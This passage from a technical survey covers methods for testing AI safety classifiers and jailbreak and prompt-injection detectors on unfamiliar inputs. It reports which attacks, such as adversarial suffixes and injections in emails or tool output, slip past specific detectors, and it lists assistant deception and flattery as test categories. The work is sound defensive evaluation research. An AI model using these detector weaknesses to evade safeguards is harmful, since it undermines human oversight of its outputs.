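A raw Mahalanobis distance means little without knowing the number of dimensions, d. For reference data, D² is a sum of d terms that each average about 1, so a typical distance is about √d, or 32 when d is 1,024. Ganguly and colleagues found that 90% of 10,000 safe embeddings formed a thin shell around the mean. A text at the mean would have a distance of zero and count as perfectly familiar, although almost nothing in the reference set resembles it. Evaluators can avoid misreading the distance by converting it into a percentile among familiar inputs not used to calculate μ and Σ.

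The centre is also misleading when the data forms separate clusters. If half the reference set lies around (−5, 0) and half around (5, 0), the mean is (0, 0), which belongs to neither group. The nearest-example score would correctly mark a point there as unusual. Computing a separate mean for each cluster solves this if the evaluator knows how many clusters there are.

Small reference sets cause a different failure. A covariance matrix estimated from 500 examples with 1,024 numbers each has zero variance in at least 525 directions, so it has no inverse. Evaluators usually add a small constant to every variance, and the choice of constant then affects the ranking.

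The formula also suggests why adding 20 harmless Swahili conversations made so much difference in the previous section's experiment. Suppose 40,000 reference conversations hardly vary in some direction, and Swahili conversations lie a distance L away in that direction. Adding 20 of them increases the variance by about (20/40,000) × L², or L²/2,000. A Swahili conversation's Mahalanobis distance along that direction is then at most L/√(L²/2,000) = √2,000, or about 45, however large L is. For comparison, Feng and colleagues give 50 to 100 as the typical range of total distances. By the same arithmetic, 20 stray jailbreaks in the reference set could make every similar jailbreak look familiar.

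### Perplexity

A language model fitted on the reference set offers another route, since it should predict familiar text well and unfamiliar text badly. If p(tⱼ) is the probability that the model assigns to token j given the tokens before it, the perplexity of a text with n tokens is:

PPL = exp[−(1/n) Σⱼ log p(tⱼ)]

If every token has probability 0.5, the perplexity is 2, as though the model were choosing between two equally likely tokens at each step. Scoring a text takes one run of the language model and no search through the training data. Feng and colleagues fine-tuned a model to predict entire safe conversations, including the user's messages, and used its perplexity as a novelty score.

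Perplexity averages over tokens, which hides short anomalies. Suppose a conversation has 1,000 tokens. The model gives 990 of them a probability of 0.5, but ten tokens in the middle, where the assistant does something bizarre, get 0.001 each. The perplexity is 2.13. A second conversation contains nothing strange, but its style is slightly unusual and every token has probability 0.45. Its perplexity is 2.22, so it ranks as further from the training data than the first.

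Feng and colleagues saw this effect when they looked at scores for single tokens. In an extremely flattering reply, many tokens were improbable, which raised the average score. In another conversation, the user asked for a pizza and the assistant called a function that calculates mortgage payments. Very few tokens were improbable, even though the behaviour was absurd.

An evaluator can instead take the highest perplexity in any window of, say, ten tokens. In the example above, that window has a perplexity of 1,000. But names, phone numbers and web addresses are also hard to predict, so many harmless texts would get high scores.

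Comparing two models helps with such strings. The evaluator scores the text with the general language model as it was before fine-tuning and with the version fitted on the reference set, then takes the difference:

novelty(x) = (1/n) Σⱼ [log p_general(tⱼ) − log p_reference(tⱼ)]

A phone number adds little to the score because it is improbable under both models, while a phrase that is common on the web but foreign to the reference set adds a lot. Using two models doubles the number of model runs, and the method works only where the general model can predict the text to some extent. It also doesn't help with attacks in plain, predictable English, which can have low perplexity under both models.

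### Disagreement within an ensemble

Classifiers trained on the same data tend to agree on inputs the data covers and may differ elsewhere, because nothing in training forced them to agree there. The evaluator trains k classifiers with different random starting points or on different samples of the data, and measures the variance of their scores p₁ to pₖ around the mean p̄:

V(x) = (1/k) Σᵢ (pᵢ − p̄)²

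If five classifiers all give a prompt a score of 0.5, the variance is zero, which suggests that the prompt is familiar but ambiguous. If they give 0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, the mean is still 0.5 but the variance is 0.1, which suggests that the training data did not determine how to score the prompt. A score of 0.5 from a single classifier would not distinguish these cases.

The method fails if all the classifiers make the same mistake. Feng and colleagues trained five guard models and found their outputs so highly correlated that the ensemble behaved much like one model. To see how correlation weakens the signal, suppose the classifiers' scores have the same mean and the same variance σ² across a set of prompts, and a correlation of ρ between any two classifiers. The average disagreement is then:

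average V = σ² (1 − ρ)(1 − 1/k)

If five classifiers' scores each have variance σ², the expected variance among their scores on an input is 0.4σ² when their pairwise correlation is 0.5, but only 0.04σ² when it is 0.95. Guard models fine-tuned from the same language model on the same dataset are likely to be correlated. Starting from different language models might help, but it costs more. Even with a shared language model, k classifiers cost k times as much to train and run as one.

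Feng and colleagues used the highest of the five scores instead of the variance. The maximum is 0.9 both for the divided ensemble above and for one in which all five scores are 0.9. It can work as an alarm, but using it as a novelty score would mislabel an obvious, familiar harm as new.

Disagreement has another weakness for evaluation, because it depends on how classifiers similar to the tested one behave. When similar classifiers disagree on an input, some of them must be wrong at any threshold between their scores. If an evaluator builds a "new" stratum from such inputs, the tested classifier is likely to do badly on it whether or not the inputs differ from the training data. Distances computed from the tested model's own activations carry the same risk to a lesser degree.

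### A classifier that separates training data from test data

The measures so far require someone to choose in advance how to describe the inputs. An evaluator can instead train a second classifier to find whatever distinguishes the test set from the training set, regardless of whether the inputs are harmful. The evaluator combines the two sets, labels each input by its source, trains the classifier on part of the combined data and tests it on the rest, so that it cannot score well simply by memorising which input came from where.

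The second classifier's AUC then measures how different the two sets are. The score for an individual input also has a precise meaning. If the mixture has equal numbers from both sets and the classifier is ideal, the probability c(x) that input x came from the test set is

c(x) = p_test(x) / [p_test(x) + p_train(x)]

where p_test(x) and p_train(x) state how common such inputs are in each set. Rearranging gives:

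p_test(x) / p_train(x) = c(x) / [1 − c(x)]

Therefore, if c(x) = 0.8, inputs like x are four times as common in the test set as in the training set. A real classifier only approximates this ratio.

The method can reveal differences that nobody thought to check for. If every test prompt lacks a final full stop, the classifier will probably detect this, and the evaluator can then fix the test set. Feng and colleagues made a narrower check, comparing conversation lengths and reading levels in their training and test sets. The distributions overlapped considerably, so neither feature alone is enough to distinguish the test sets from the training set. A trained classifier would compare many more features, alone and in combination.

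Its sensitivity is also a weakness. Once the classifier can identify the test set perfectly by the missing full stop, it gives every test prompt a score near 1, even copies of training prompts with the full stop removed, so the scores no longer rank the prompts usefully. A prompt's score also depends on the rest of the test set. A thousand similar bizarre prompts would get high scores, but a single one may not, because it gives the classifier too little to learn from. An AUC near 1 doesn't necessarily mean there is a problem, as the film and business reviews in the previous section showed.

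### Asking a language model about a named property

Sometimes the evaluator knows exactly which property is supposed to be new in the test data, such as extreme flattery of the user. A language model can then check each training example for that property. Feng and colleagues audited samples of their training and test data this way. They wrote one or more rules for each test set and told the model how to combine them with "and" or "or". The model assessed each rule separately before printing 1 for a match or 0 for no match.

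| Property | Matches in the guard model's training data | Matches in the test set |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak | 2.9% | 98.0% |
| Deception about missing or failed tools | 1.4% | 99.2% |
| Extreme flattery | 0.3% | 100.0% |
| Subtly steering the user into harm | 7.8% | 92.8% |
| Reply in Swahili | 0.3% | 100.0% |

They attribute most matches in the training data to mistakes by the judge. This is plausible for the low figures. A reply in Swahili should be among the easiest properties to recognise, so if its 0.3% match rate consists of mistakes, a similar rate for extreme flattery is no cause for concern. The 7.8% is harder to explain this way, because it is about 6,600 of the 85,164 training conversations. Even if nine in ten were mistakes, more than 600 real examples would remain.

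The evaluator can correct for mistakes if they know how often the judge makes them. Let q be the observed share of matches, s the share of true examples that the judge recognises, and f the share of other examples that it wrongly matches. The true share is then:

π = (q − f) / (s − f)

If s is 92.8%, as measured on the test set, and q and f are both 7.8%, the true share is zero. If f is 5% instead, the true share is 3.2%, or about 2,700 conversations. The conclusion depends almost entirely on f, so people need to check many of the matches by hand.

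How broadly the rules are worded also matters. Feng and colleagues' rule for deception about tools matched, among others, any conversation in which a tool call returned an error. A rule this broad is useful for searching the training data, because if no tool ever fails there, no assistant can lie about a failure. It is less useful for verifying the test set, because a match doesn't establish that the assistant lied.

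Reading all the data takes a lot of work, since each property requires another pass. Yang and colleagues reduced this work by using embeddings to find the training examples most similar to each test question, then asking GPT-4 whether any was a rewording of it. On the exam questions discussed above, this method gave F1 scores of 0.94 or higher for every subject, in English and Chinese. But GPT-4 checks only the examples that the embedding search finds, so a translation that the search misses stays undetected.

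The judge also needs a definition of a match. Yang and colleagues found training and test problems in GSM-8K that differed only in names and numbers, and left open whether these should count as contamination. A safety evaluator faces the same decision when two requests differ only in which poison they mention. The larger limitation is that someone has to name the property first, so this method can only confirm kinds of novelty that someone already suspects.

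### Whether the measures agree

The table summarises the practical differences.

| Measure | What it takes | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| n-gram overlap | An index of the training text | Verbatim copies | Paraphrases and translations |
| Similarity to nearest example | An embedding of every example | Paraphrases, if the embedding suits them | Familiar techniques without a close neighbour |
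| Mahalanobis distance | A mean and a covariance matrix | Departures in directions where training data varies little | Gaps between clusters |
| Perplexity | A language model fitted on the reference set | Oddities spread over many tokens | Short anomalies in long texts |
| Ensemble disagreement | Several trained classifiers | Inputs on which training left the label open | Mistakes that all the classifiers share |
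| Training-or-test classifier | A sizeable test set and a second classifier | Unsuspected differences between datasets | Single unusual inputs |
| Language model as judge | Many model runs and a written rule | A kind of content or behaviour named in advance | Anything nobody named |

Measures that detect such different things can rank the same inputs differently, and recent results suggest that they often do. Ganguly and colleagues applied nine existing novelty scores to embeddings from a single model and tested how well each separated safe prompts from various harmful texts. On a dataset of hateful and offensive tweets, the OpenMax score reached an AUC of 0.797 and the AdaScale score only 0.106.

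OpenMax rated the harmful text as further from the training data in 79.7% of all pairs of one harmful and one safe text, while AdaScale did so in 10.6%. Ignoring ties, the two scores must therefore have ordered at least 69.1% of the pairs in opposite ways. On prompts about misuse of code, AdaScale had the higher AUC, at 0.703 compared with 0.290 for OpenMax, so neither score is better in every case. Some of this disagreement may come from adapting the scores to text embeddings. But even the two closely related distances discussed earlier, with AUCs of 0.733 and 0.944, must have ordered at least 21% of the pairs differently.

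Feng and colleagues compared different kinds of measure. In their Swahili test, the monitor that included Mahalanobis distance flagged nearly every harmless conversation, while the one that included perplexity flagged only about a tenth. A language model that has seen Swahili in pretraining may predict it fairly well, while the guard model's activations still differ from those for English. But the two monitors weighted their novelty scores differently, which may explain part of the gap. Adding perplexity helped more with flattery, and adding Mahalanobis distance helped more with insecure code.

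Evaluators can use Kendall's τ to measure how well two distance scores agree on their own test prompts. It is the share of prompt pairs that the scores put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. It is 1 for identical rankings, 0 when the two shares are equal, and −1 for reversed rankings. When τ is low, evaluators can group the prompts by each score separately and compare recall across the groups. If recall falls on the prompts furthest from the training data by perplexity but not on those furthest by embedding similarity, unusual wording is a more likely cause than unfamiliar meaning.

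## Turning a novelty measure into a fair comparison

A novelty score ranks test inputs from most to least familiar. To learn whether a classifier does worse on the unfamiliar ones, an evaluator must still group the inputs and compare results across the groups. Researchers studying image recognition and hate speech developed three ways of doing this: binning test inputs by distance, holding out clusters of similar examples, and retraining the model after removing the training examples nearest to the test set.

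### Binning by distance

Binning takes the least work because it needs only one trained classifier. In *Probing Predictions on OOD Images via Nearest Categories*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) trained image classifiers with one class left out, such as airplanes, then tested them on images of that class. They measured each image's pixel-by-pixel distance to the closest training image and sorted the images by that distance into five bins of equal size.

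A classifier without the label "airplane" cannot classify an airplane correctly, so researchers counted how often the classifier gave an image the same label as the nearest training image. Agreement was generally higher for images closer to the training data, both for unseen classes and for blurred or otherwise corrupted images. The trend was less apparent when they measured distance between a network's internal features instead of pixels, and they found no clear trend for handwritten digits. A safety evaluator can count correct flags instead, because "unsafe" is still the right label for a new kind of harm. However, the result may depend just as much on the distance measure.

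Bins can have equal numbers of inputs or fixed cut-offs. Fixed cut-offs can produce bins that are too small to be useful, or whose sizes depend heavily on which text is compared. *StepGuard* (2026), which describes a guard model for AI agents, compares each of the 1,000 tasks in a benchmark called ATBench with its nearest training example, using cosine similarity. Based on the user's instructions alone, a "near-duplicate" bin for similarities of at least 0.90 would have 3 tasks, and a "distant" bin for those below 0.80 would have 773. With descriptions of the agent's tools added to the text, the "distant" bin would have only 78.

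Bins with equal numbers of test inputs are never empty, but their edges depend on the test set. The most distant fifth of one benchmark may be closer to the training data than the nearest fifth of another, so evaluators should publish the bin edges with the results.

### Holding out clusters

Binning can only sort existing test inputs, most of which may be familiar. An evaluator can create unfamiliar inputs by removing a whole region of the data from training. *Latent Feature-Based Data Splits to Improve Generalisation Evaluation* (Züfle, 2023) did this with about 20,000 social media posts labelled as hateful, offensive or normal.

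Züfle fine-tuned the language model BERT on the posts and extracted its internal representation of each one, compressed to 50 numbers. A clustering algorithm grouped posts with similar representations. Züfle assigned clusters to the training or test set so that the test set held 10% of the posts and had the same class proportions as the training set. Züfle then trained a fresh BERT on the new training set.

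One assignment rule chose clusters whose class counts added up to the right totals, wherever they lay. A test cluster could then have training clusters all around it. Another rule, called closest-split, started with an outlying cluster and added its neighbours, which removed one large region from training. On this dataset, the first rule lowered accuracy by around 15 points compared with a random split. Closest-split lowered it much further:

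| Test data | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Random split | 68.3% | 0.836 |
| Closest-split | 29.7% | 0.465 |
| Random sample set aside earlier, same training data as closest-split | 67.1% | 0.826 |

Random guessing among three classes would give about 33%. The last row shows that a model can still learn the task from the closest-split training set, so the sharp drop in the second row comes from the test posts.

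It is less clear that novelty caused the collapse. Züfle's plots show that the test clusters came from a region where posts of different classes were mixed. The BERT model that supplied the representations had been fine-tuned on these posts and their labels but still had not separated the classes, so the posts were probably hard to classify, whether or not they were new. On a second dataset, Züfle also built splits from models with no hate speech training, and these splits lowered accuracy little or not at all. Züfle concludes that a challenging split needs task-specific features, but another possible explanation is that such features pick out difficult posts.

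The source of the posts may have contributed too. In one closest-split, 75% of the test posts came from the social network Gab, compared with 46% of the whole dataset.

Züfle wanted a split that approximates the worst conditions a classifier might meet, and difficult posts are suitable for that. An evaluator who wants to know how much novelty lowers a classifier's performance needs a different design.

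### Removing the nearest training examples

Another approach is to keep the test set fixed and change the training data. In their 2023 study of CLIP, Mayilvahanan and colleagues started with about 200 million captioned images and removed 50, 100 or 150 million of them. They removed the images most similar to the test set first ("near-pruning"), the least similar first ("far-pruning"), or images at random, then retrained the model on each reduced set.

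Near-pruning lowered accuracy on the test sketches much faster than random pruning did. Far-pruning lowered it comparatively little, and accuracy held steady even with half the images removed.

This design supports a causal claim because the test images are the same for every model, so their difficulty, labels and style cannot explain a change in accuracy. Random pruning measures how much accuracy falls because the training set is smaller. Any further fall under near-pruning must come from which images the researchers removed, apart from chance differences between training runs.

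Binning gives only a correlation, because the near and far bins contain different images. For example, CLIP was more accurate on sketches with near-duplicates in its training data. But sketches copied widely across the web might also be clearer drawings, which a model might classify better even without training on the copies.

Pruning tens of millions of images removes much more than close matches, so Mayilvahanan and colleagues also tried a narrower cut. They removed only the 8.3 million images that were closer to some test sketch than any photograph in ImageNet, an older and smaller collection, was. Accuracy on sketches fell from 50.2% to 44.8%. Accuracy on ordinary photographs barely changed, from 68.7% to 68.3%, so the pruned model had not simply become worse at everything.

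Each of these models took several days to train on eight GPUs, but most safety classifiers take much less computation to retrain. StepGuard's developers removed 186 of 3,000 training examples because they used a tool whose description closely matched one in the benchmarks. After the developers retrained the model, its average accuracy on four benchmarks rose from 79.2% to 80.9%. They conclude that overlap in tools is unlikely to be the main reason for the model's performance.

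The evidence for this is fairly weak. They did not remove 186 random examples for comparison, and they trained only one model on each dataset. Accuracy on individual benchmarks changed by between −2.4 and +3.2 points, which could be ordinary variation between training runs. The filter also removed only tools with a similarity above 0.90. On two of the benchmarks, the closest match for more than three-quarters of the tasks had a similarity between 0.80 and 0.90, so many similar tools probably remained in the training data.

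### Separating novelty from difficulty

The same idea works for a whole group of inputs, such as a topic or a jailbreak technique. The evaluator trains one classifier with examples of the group and another without them, then tests both on the same unseen members of the group. Suppose two groups give these results:

| Group | Recall when trained with the group | Recall when trained without it | Cost of novelty |
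|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 70% | 25 points |
| B | 75% | 70% | 5 points |

Novelty lowers the classifier's score by 25 points in group A but only 5 in group B, where the low score is mostly due to the inputs being hard to classify. An evaluator who only held the groups out would see 70% for both and might conclude that the classifier generalises equally badly to each. Collecting training examples should help a lot with A, while B may need a better model or clearer labels.

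The usual comparison between familiar and held-out inputs adds these two effects together. Let F be recall on familiar inputs, and let W and H be recall on the group when the classifier was trained with it and without it. Then:

F − H = (F − W) + (W − H)

The first bracket is the difference in difficulty, and the second is the drop in performance due to novelty. If F is 97%, the total gap is 27 points for both groups. In group A, 2 points come from difficulty and 25 from novelty, while in group B, 22 come from difficulty and 5 from novelty.

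For the comparison to be fair, the two training sets should be the same size, so the evaluator replaces the removed examples with others. Paraphrases of the test inputs must stay out of both training sets. Both classifiers also need thresholds that give the same false positive rate, since a classifier can gain recall by flagging more inputs.

StepGuard ran a version of this test. It trained one model on two sources of risk, such as malicious instructions from the user, and another on all eight sources in its data. Both models were trained on the same number of examples.

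| Model | Accuracy on the two shared sources | Accuracy on the other six |
|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 46.1% | 49.6% |
| Trained on two sources | 76.3% | 74.9% |
| Trained on eight sources | 82.2% | 76.8% |

Based on the last column, novelty seems to have lowered the score by only 1.9 points. But the narrowly trained model scored 5.9 points lower than the other model on the two sources both had seen, even though all its risk examples came from those two. Something other than novelty must explain that gap. Varied training data may improve the model overall, or the two training runs may have differed by chance.

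In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) made a more revealing comparison. They studied MTK, a detector that compares a prompt's activations inside a language model with those of 1,600 reference prompts, half of them harmful, and flags unusual patterns. One test attack, SAA, places a harmful request in a template and adds a suffix meant to make the model comply. They set MTK's threshold to give a 5% false positive rate on prompts from real users.

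They first put 850 different requests into the SAA template, with and without the suffix. With Llama-3 as the language model, MTK caught 0.7% of the prompts with the suffix and 96.9% of those without it. The requests were identical, so the suffix must have caused the misses. This doesn't establish that the suffix worked because it was unfamiliar, since it might defeat MTK even if the reference set were full of similar suffixes.

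To test that, they replaced 200 of the harmful reference prompts with SAA-style prompts that did not appear in the test. As a control, they replaced the same 200 with ordinary harmful prompts. They reset the threshold each time and averaged over three versions of each reference set. The table gives recall on SAA prompts:

| Language model | Original reference set | Ordinary replacements | SAA-style replacements |
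|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 | 0.2% | 0.2% | 100% |
| Vicuna | 1.1% | 0.9% | 100% |
| Llama-2 | 4.0% | 0.0% | 70.6% |
| Mistral | 43.8% | 35.7% | 32.4% |

For Llama-3 and Vicuna, nearly all the misses occurred because the reference set lacked similar prompts. For Mistral, adding similar prompts did not help at all, and it reduced average recall on the eleven other attack families to 9.5%, compared with 41.7% in the control. The recall lost to novelty therefore depends on the particular combination of classifier, training data and attack, and evaluators can't assume it will be the same for another classifier.

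Comparing only one pair of classifiers can also mislead. When Tehabsim and colleagues kept Mistral's test prompts fixed and redrew only the reference prompts at random, recall on SAA ranged from 0% to 100%. Evaluators should repeat the comparison with several training sets and report the spread.

People outside the company that built a guard model usually can't retrain it, so they have to compare its scores on different prompts. For example, in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025), one guard model's score fell from 64.8 on public prompts to 24.1 on novel ones, but the novel prompts may also have been harder.

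### How many inputs each stratum needs

Dividing a test set into strata leaves fewer inputs in each. If a classifier catches a share R of n independent unsafe prompts, the standard error of that share is approximately:

√[R(1 − R)/n]

Suppose a classifier catches 40 of 100 harmful prompts. The standard error is 4.9 percentage points, and the 95% confidence interval for its recall is about 31% to 50%. Intervals calculated this way contain the true recall in about 95% of repeated samples. If the evaluator splits the same 100 prompts into five bins of 20, a bin with 8 catches has an interval of about 22% to 61%. Halving the width of an interval takes four times as many prompts.

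Testing two classifiers on the same prompts gives a more precise comparison, because only the prompts on which they disagree affect the difference. Suppose that, of 100 prompts from group B, the classifier trained with that group catches 8 that the other misses and misses 3 that the other catches. The difference in catch rate is 5 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about −1 to 11. If each classifier had been tested on a separate set of 100 prompts, the interval would run from about −7 to 17. Even the paired test has too few prompts to show that novelty lowers the catch rate in group B.

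These calculations assume independent prompts. Paraphrases of one request tend to succeed or fail together, so they provide less information. If prompts come in families of m, and ρ is the correlation between results within a family, the effective sample size is:

n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

If 100 prompts consist of five paraphrases each of 20 requests, and results on paraphrases of the same request have a correlation of 0.5, the prompts carry about as much information as 33 independent ones. The interval around 40% widens to roughly 23% to 57%. The original SAA test set is an extreme case, because all its prompts contain the same request. Tehabsim and colleagues built their set of 850 different requests for this reason.

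Evaluators can also handle the problem by resampling whole families when they compute an interval. *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift* (2026), a study of robot failures, similarly recommends resampling recordings of a robot's actions by whole episode, since neighbouring steps belong to the same episode.

Measuring low false positive rates takes even larger samples. In a test on 100 safe prompts, a classifier with a true false positive rate of 1% has a 37% chance of flagging none, and one with a true rate of 3% has a 19% chance of flagging at most one. The test therefore can't distinguish the two reliably. Even if a classifier flags none of the 100, its true rate could plausibly be as high as 3%. Supporting a claim that the rate is below 1% takes about 300 safe prompts with no false alarms, and measuring a rate of 1% to within half a percentage point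 takes about 1,500.

### Keeping the mix of safe and unsafe inputs equal

Strata also need the same proportion of safe and unsafe inputs, unless the evaluator uses only measures that ignore it. Take a classifier with a recall of 60% and a false positive rate of 5% on both familiar and new inputs:

| | 20% unsafe | 80% unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 88% | 67% |
| Share of flags that are correct (precision) | 75% | 98% |

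If the familiar stratum is 20% unsafe and the new one is 80% unsafe, that difference, not novelty, lowers accuracy by 21 points and raises precision by 23. The area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) also changes with the share of unsafe inputs. *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift* points out that a random ranking gets an AUPRC equal to the share of positive cases, which here would be 0.2 in the familiar stratum and 0.8 in the new one.

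The AUC, recall and the false positive rate don't depend on the proportions of safe and unsafe inputs, though each becomes imprecise if a stratum has few inputs of one class. The safe inputs should also be new in the same way as the unsafe ones. If the unsafe prompts are in Swahili and the safe ones in English, a classifier can get a perfect AUC by recognising the language.

### A misplaced threshold or a lost ranking

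When recall falls in a new stratum, the classifier may still score unsafe inputs above safe ones but have its threshold in the wrong place. Developers can fix this by moving the threshold. If the classifier can no longer rank unsafe inputs above safe ones, they need different training data or a different classifier.

Tehabsim and colleagues found both kinds of failure on SAA prompts. HiddenDetect, in the table below, is another detector that uses activations. All thresholds were set for a 5% false positive rate on real-user prompts.

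| Detector and language model | AUC | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| MTK, Llama-2 | 0.942 | 11.4% |
| MTK, Llama-3 | 0.918 | 0.2% |
| Linear probe, Llama-3 | 0.586 | 0% |
| HiddenDetect, Llama-3 | 0.090 | 0% |

MTK ranked SAA prompts above most harmless ones, but their scores fell just below the threshold for flagging. With Llama-2, lowering the threshold raised recall from 11.4% to 100%, while the false positive rate rose from 5.4% to 7.6%. Moving the threshold would not help the other two detectors, because the probe ranked the prompts little better than chance and HiddenDetect gave SAA prompts lower scores than harmless ones in about 91% of pairs. Ranking also failed on Züfle's closest-split, where the AUC fell below 0.5.

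A threshold can also be too low for new inputs, so that the classifier flags more harmless prompts than intended and its recall looks better than it is. Tehabsim and colleagues set MTK's threshold for a 5% false positive rate on Dolly, a curated collection of harmless instructions. On prompts from real users, the actual rate was between 11.6% and 27.2%, depending on the language model. When they reset the threshold using real-user prompts, average recall across twelve attack families fell from 96.5% to 57.0% with Llama-2.

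To tell these failures apart, an evaluator can report four numbers for each stratum: recall and the false positive rate at the threshold in use, the AUC, and recall after resetting the threshold to the tolerated false positive rate on safe inputs from that stratum. If the AUC stays high and resetting restores recall, the threshold was the problem. A low AUC means the ranking has failed. MTK's results on SAA fall between these cases, because its AUC is high but its recall is still poor at a 5% false positive rate. This is fixable if the developer can accept a false positive rate of 7.6%.

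*Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) examines probes that developers keep unchanged while they update the underlying language model. After the updates, the probes still ranked inputs well, but a threshold set for a 5% false positive rate no longer produced that rate. Recalibrating on harmless inputs restored it only if those inputs came from the same population as the ones used to validate the original threshold.

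*Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026) reports a similar problem in robotics. One standard method of setting thresholds met its false positive target in 57% to 71% of runs on familiar tasks, but in at most 21% of runs on unfamiliar ones. Another method tested in the paper gives no threshold when the data can't support the target.

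A good threshold for each stratum is useful in deployment only if the system can tell which stratum a message belongs to. A developer can set a separate threshold for Swahili because software can identify the language before the classifier runs. But developers have no examples from which to set a threshold for a jailbreak technique that nobody has seen before.

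## Leaving out whole datasets, topics and input formats

An evaluator can simulate new kinds of input by leaving a whole dataset, topic or input format out of training and then testing the classifier on it. A classifier that handles one of these kinds of removal well may fail badly on another.

### Each dataset in turn

Leave-one-dataset-out testing repeats this removal for every dataset in a collection. With K datasets, the evaluator trains K classifiers and tests each on the dataset left out of its training. The method is well established in other areas of machine learning, and Fomin applied it to probes that detect malicious prompts.

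The collection has 18 datasets with about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. Malicious prompts include plainly harmful requests, jailbreaks, attempts to extract a secret password, and prompt injections, which are instructions that an attacker hides in material an AI system processes, such as an email or a tool's output. Harmless prompts include everyday instructions and emails from the energy company Enron. Two datasets share a password setup, so Fomin merged them for this test, which leaves 17. The probe is a logistic regression on the language model's activations at the last token of the user's message.

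The drop in AUC from 0.996 to 0.912 mentioned at the start is for Llama-3.1-8B. The 0.996 comes from ordinary cross-validation, which shuffles the data and tests on each fifth in turn, and the 0.912 comes from leaving out whole datasets. Across four language models, the drop ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 points. The Llama probe's AUC was 0.997 on official test sets, which come from the same sources as the training data. The table gives accuracy for the six datasets that have an official test set.

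| Dataset | Accuracy on its official test set | Accuracy when left out of training |
|---|---|---|
| Mosscap (password extraction) | 99.5% | 79.4% |
| Jayavibhav (jailbreaks, hijacked instructions) | 94.5% | 69.1% |
| Qualifire (jailbreaks, role-play) | 95.8% | 77.8% |
| Enron (harmless emails) | 99.2% | 82.6% |
| SafeGuard (manipulated context) | 97.9% | 96.7% |
| Deepset (overridden instructions, political bias) | 80.2% | 77.7% |

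The two columns use different samples from each dataset, so they only roughly compare training with and without that dataset. Still, they show that the probe does poorly on Deepset even after training on it, and on Qualifire mainly when Qualifire is left out of training.

Datasets of the same kind can give very different results. AdvBench and HarmBench both consist of harmful requests, yet at a threshold of 0.5 the probe caught 90.8% of AdvBench and only 42.8% of HarmBench when each was left out of training. Reading the activations four tokens later raised recall on HarmBench to 65.0%, but it lowered recall on LLMail, a set of attacks hidden in emails, from 71.4% to 29.1%. The language model matters as much. Recall on InjecAgent, where the attack is in a tool's output, was 98.9% with Llama-3.1-8B and 0% with Qwen-3.5-2B.

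Even the 90.8% depends on which datasets remained in training. When Fomin left out AdvBench and HarmBench together instead of one at a time, recall on the pair fell from about 71% to 45%, so training on at least one of them had helped with the other. Leaving out all the jailbreak datasets together, or all the injection datasets, changed accuracy on them by only about one point compared with leaving them out one at a time.

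Copies of the left-out prompts can also remain in the training data. Fomin found that 10.5% of the prompts had an exact duplicate in another dataset, all of them harmless. If Dolly and OpenOrca, two sets of everyday instructions, share a prompt, leaving out Dolly still leaves a copy in OpenOrca. The measured accuracy on harmless prompts is therefore probably a little too high. Fomin also warns that if the datasets were all made in similar ways, the test understates how much worse a classifier will do in use.

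### Features that depend on one dataset

Eleven of the 17 datasets contain only malicious or only harmless prompts, so a probe that can recognise one of these datasets can label its prompts correctly without assessing the requests. Fomin trained a second classifier to identify which dataset each prompt came from. It was right 96.6% of the time, compared with 5.6% for random guessing among the original 18 datasets.

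This result shows that the information is available to the probe, which may or may not use it. Fomin looked for signs of use with a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites activations as a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero. Each number is called a feature and ideally stands for one concept, such as toxic role-play. A logistic regression trained on these features gives feature j a weight wⱼ. Let wⱼ⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ be its weight when dataset i is missing from training. The feature's retention is:

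rⱼ = minᵢ (wⱼ⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ / wⱼ)

Suppose a feature has a weight of 2.0 in the full classifier. Its weight is 1.9 without one dataset, 2.1 without another and 0.06 without a third. The ratios to the full weight are 0.95, 1.05 and 0.03, so its retention is the lowest of these, 0.03. Almost all of its weight depended on the third dataset. A negative retention means the weight changed sign.

Fomin calls a feature a shortcut if its retention is at most 0.5. Of the 50 features with the largest weights, 14 (28%) are shortcuts with Llama-3.1-8B and 22 (44%) with Gemma-3-27B. For Llama, the share rises from 14% with a cut-off of 0.3 to 56% with a cut-off of 0.7. Six of Llama's 14 shortcuts were active at least 1.5 times as often on malicious prompts as on harmless ones, so someone who checked only that ratio would have mistaken them for real signs of an attack.

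A feature with low retention may still be relevant to harm. Mosscap contributed six of the shortcuts and nearly all the password-extraction attacks in the collection. A feature that correctly represents "this person wants the password" would lose most of its weight without Mosscap, because it would help classify little of the remaining training data. Retention therefore measures dependence on a dataset, which includes more than reliance on irrelevant cues.

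Fomin also removed all 14 shortcuts from the Llama classifier. The average AUC on left-out datasets with both classes only changed from 0.867 to 0.866, because other features contained much of the same information. Fomin therefore does not claim that shortcuts cause the drop in performance on left-out datasets. Single-class datasets don't explain all of the drop either, since the average gap was 12.5 points on five datasets with both classes.

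### Seven attempts to close the gap

If the probe relies on which dataset an input came from, making that information harder to use should help. Fomin tried seven ways of doing this, six with Llama-3.1-8B and one with Gemma-3-27B.

| Remedy | Change in overall accuracy on left-out datasets |
|---|---|
| Train against a second network that tries to identify the dataset | +0.4 points |
| Delete the 16 directions in the activations that best identify the dataset | −1.75 |
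| Weight each prompt by 1 / (size of its dataset) | −1.0 |
| Weight each prompt by 1 / √(size of its dataset) | −0.5 |
| Give attack categories equal weight | −0.8 |
| Balance safe and unsafe prompts | −0.1 to 0.0 |
| Set the shortcut features to zero (Gemma) | +0.7 |

None of them came close to closing the gap. The second row is the most informative, because deleting the directions that identify the dataset made the probe less accurate overall. Accuracy rose by 21.4 points on LLMail but fell by 34.4 on InjecAgent. Deleting 16 random directions instead changed accuracy by only 0.02 points on average, so the directions that identify the dataset must also carry information the probe needs to recognise attacks.

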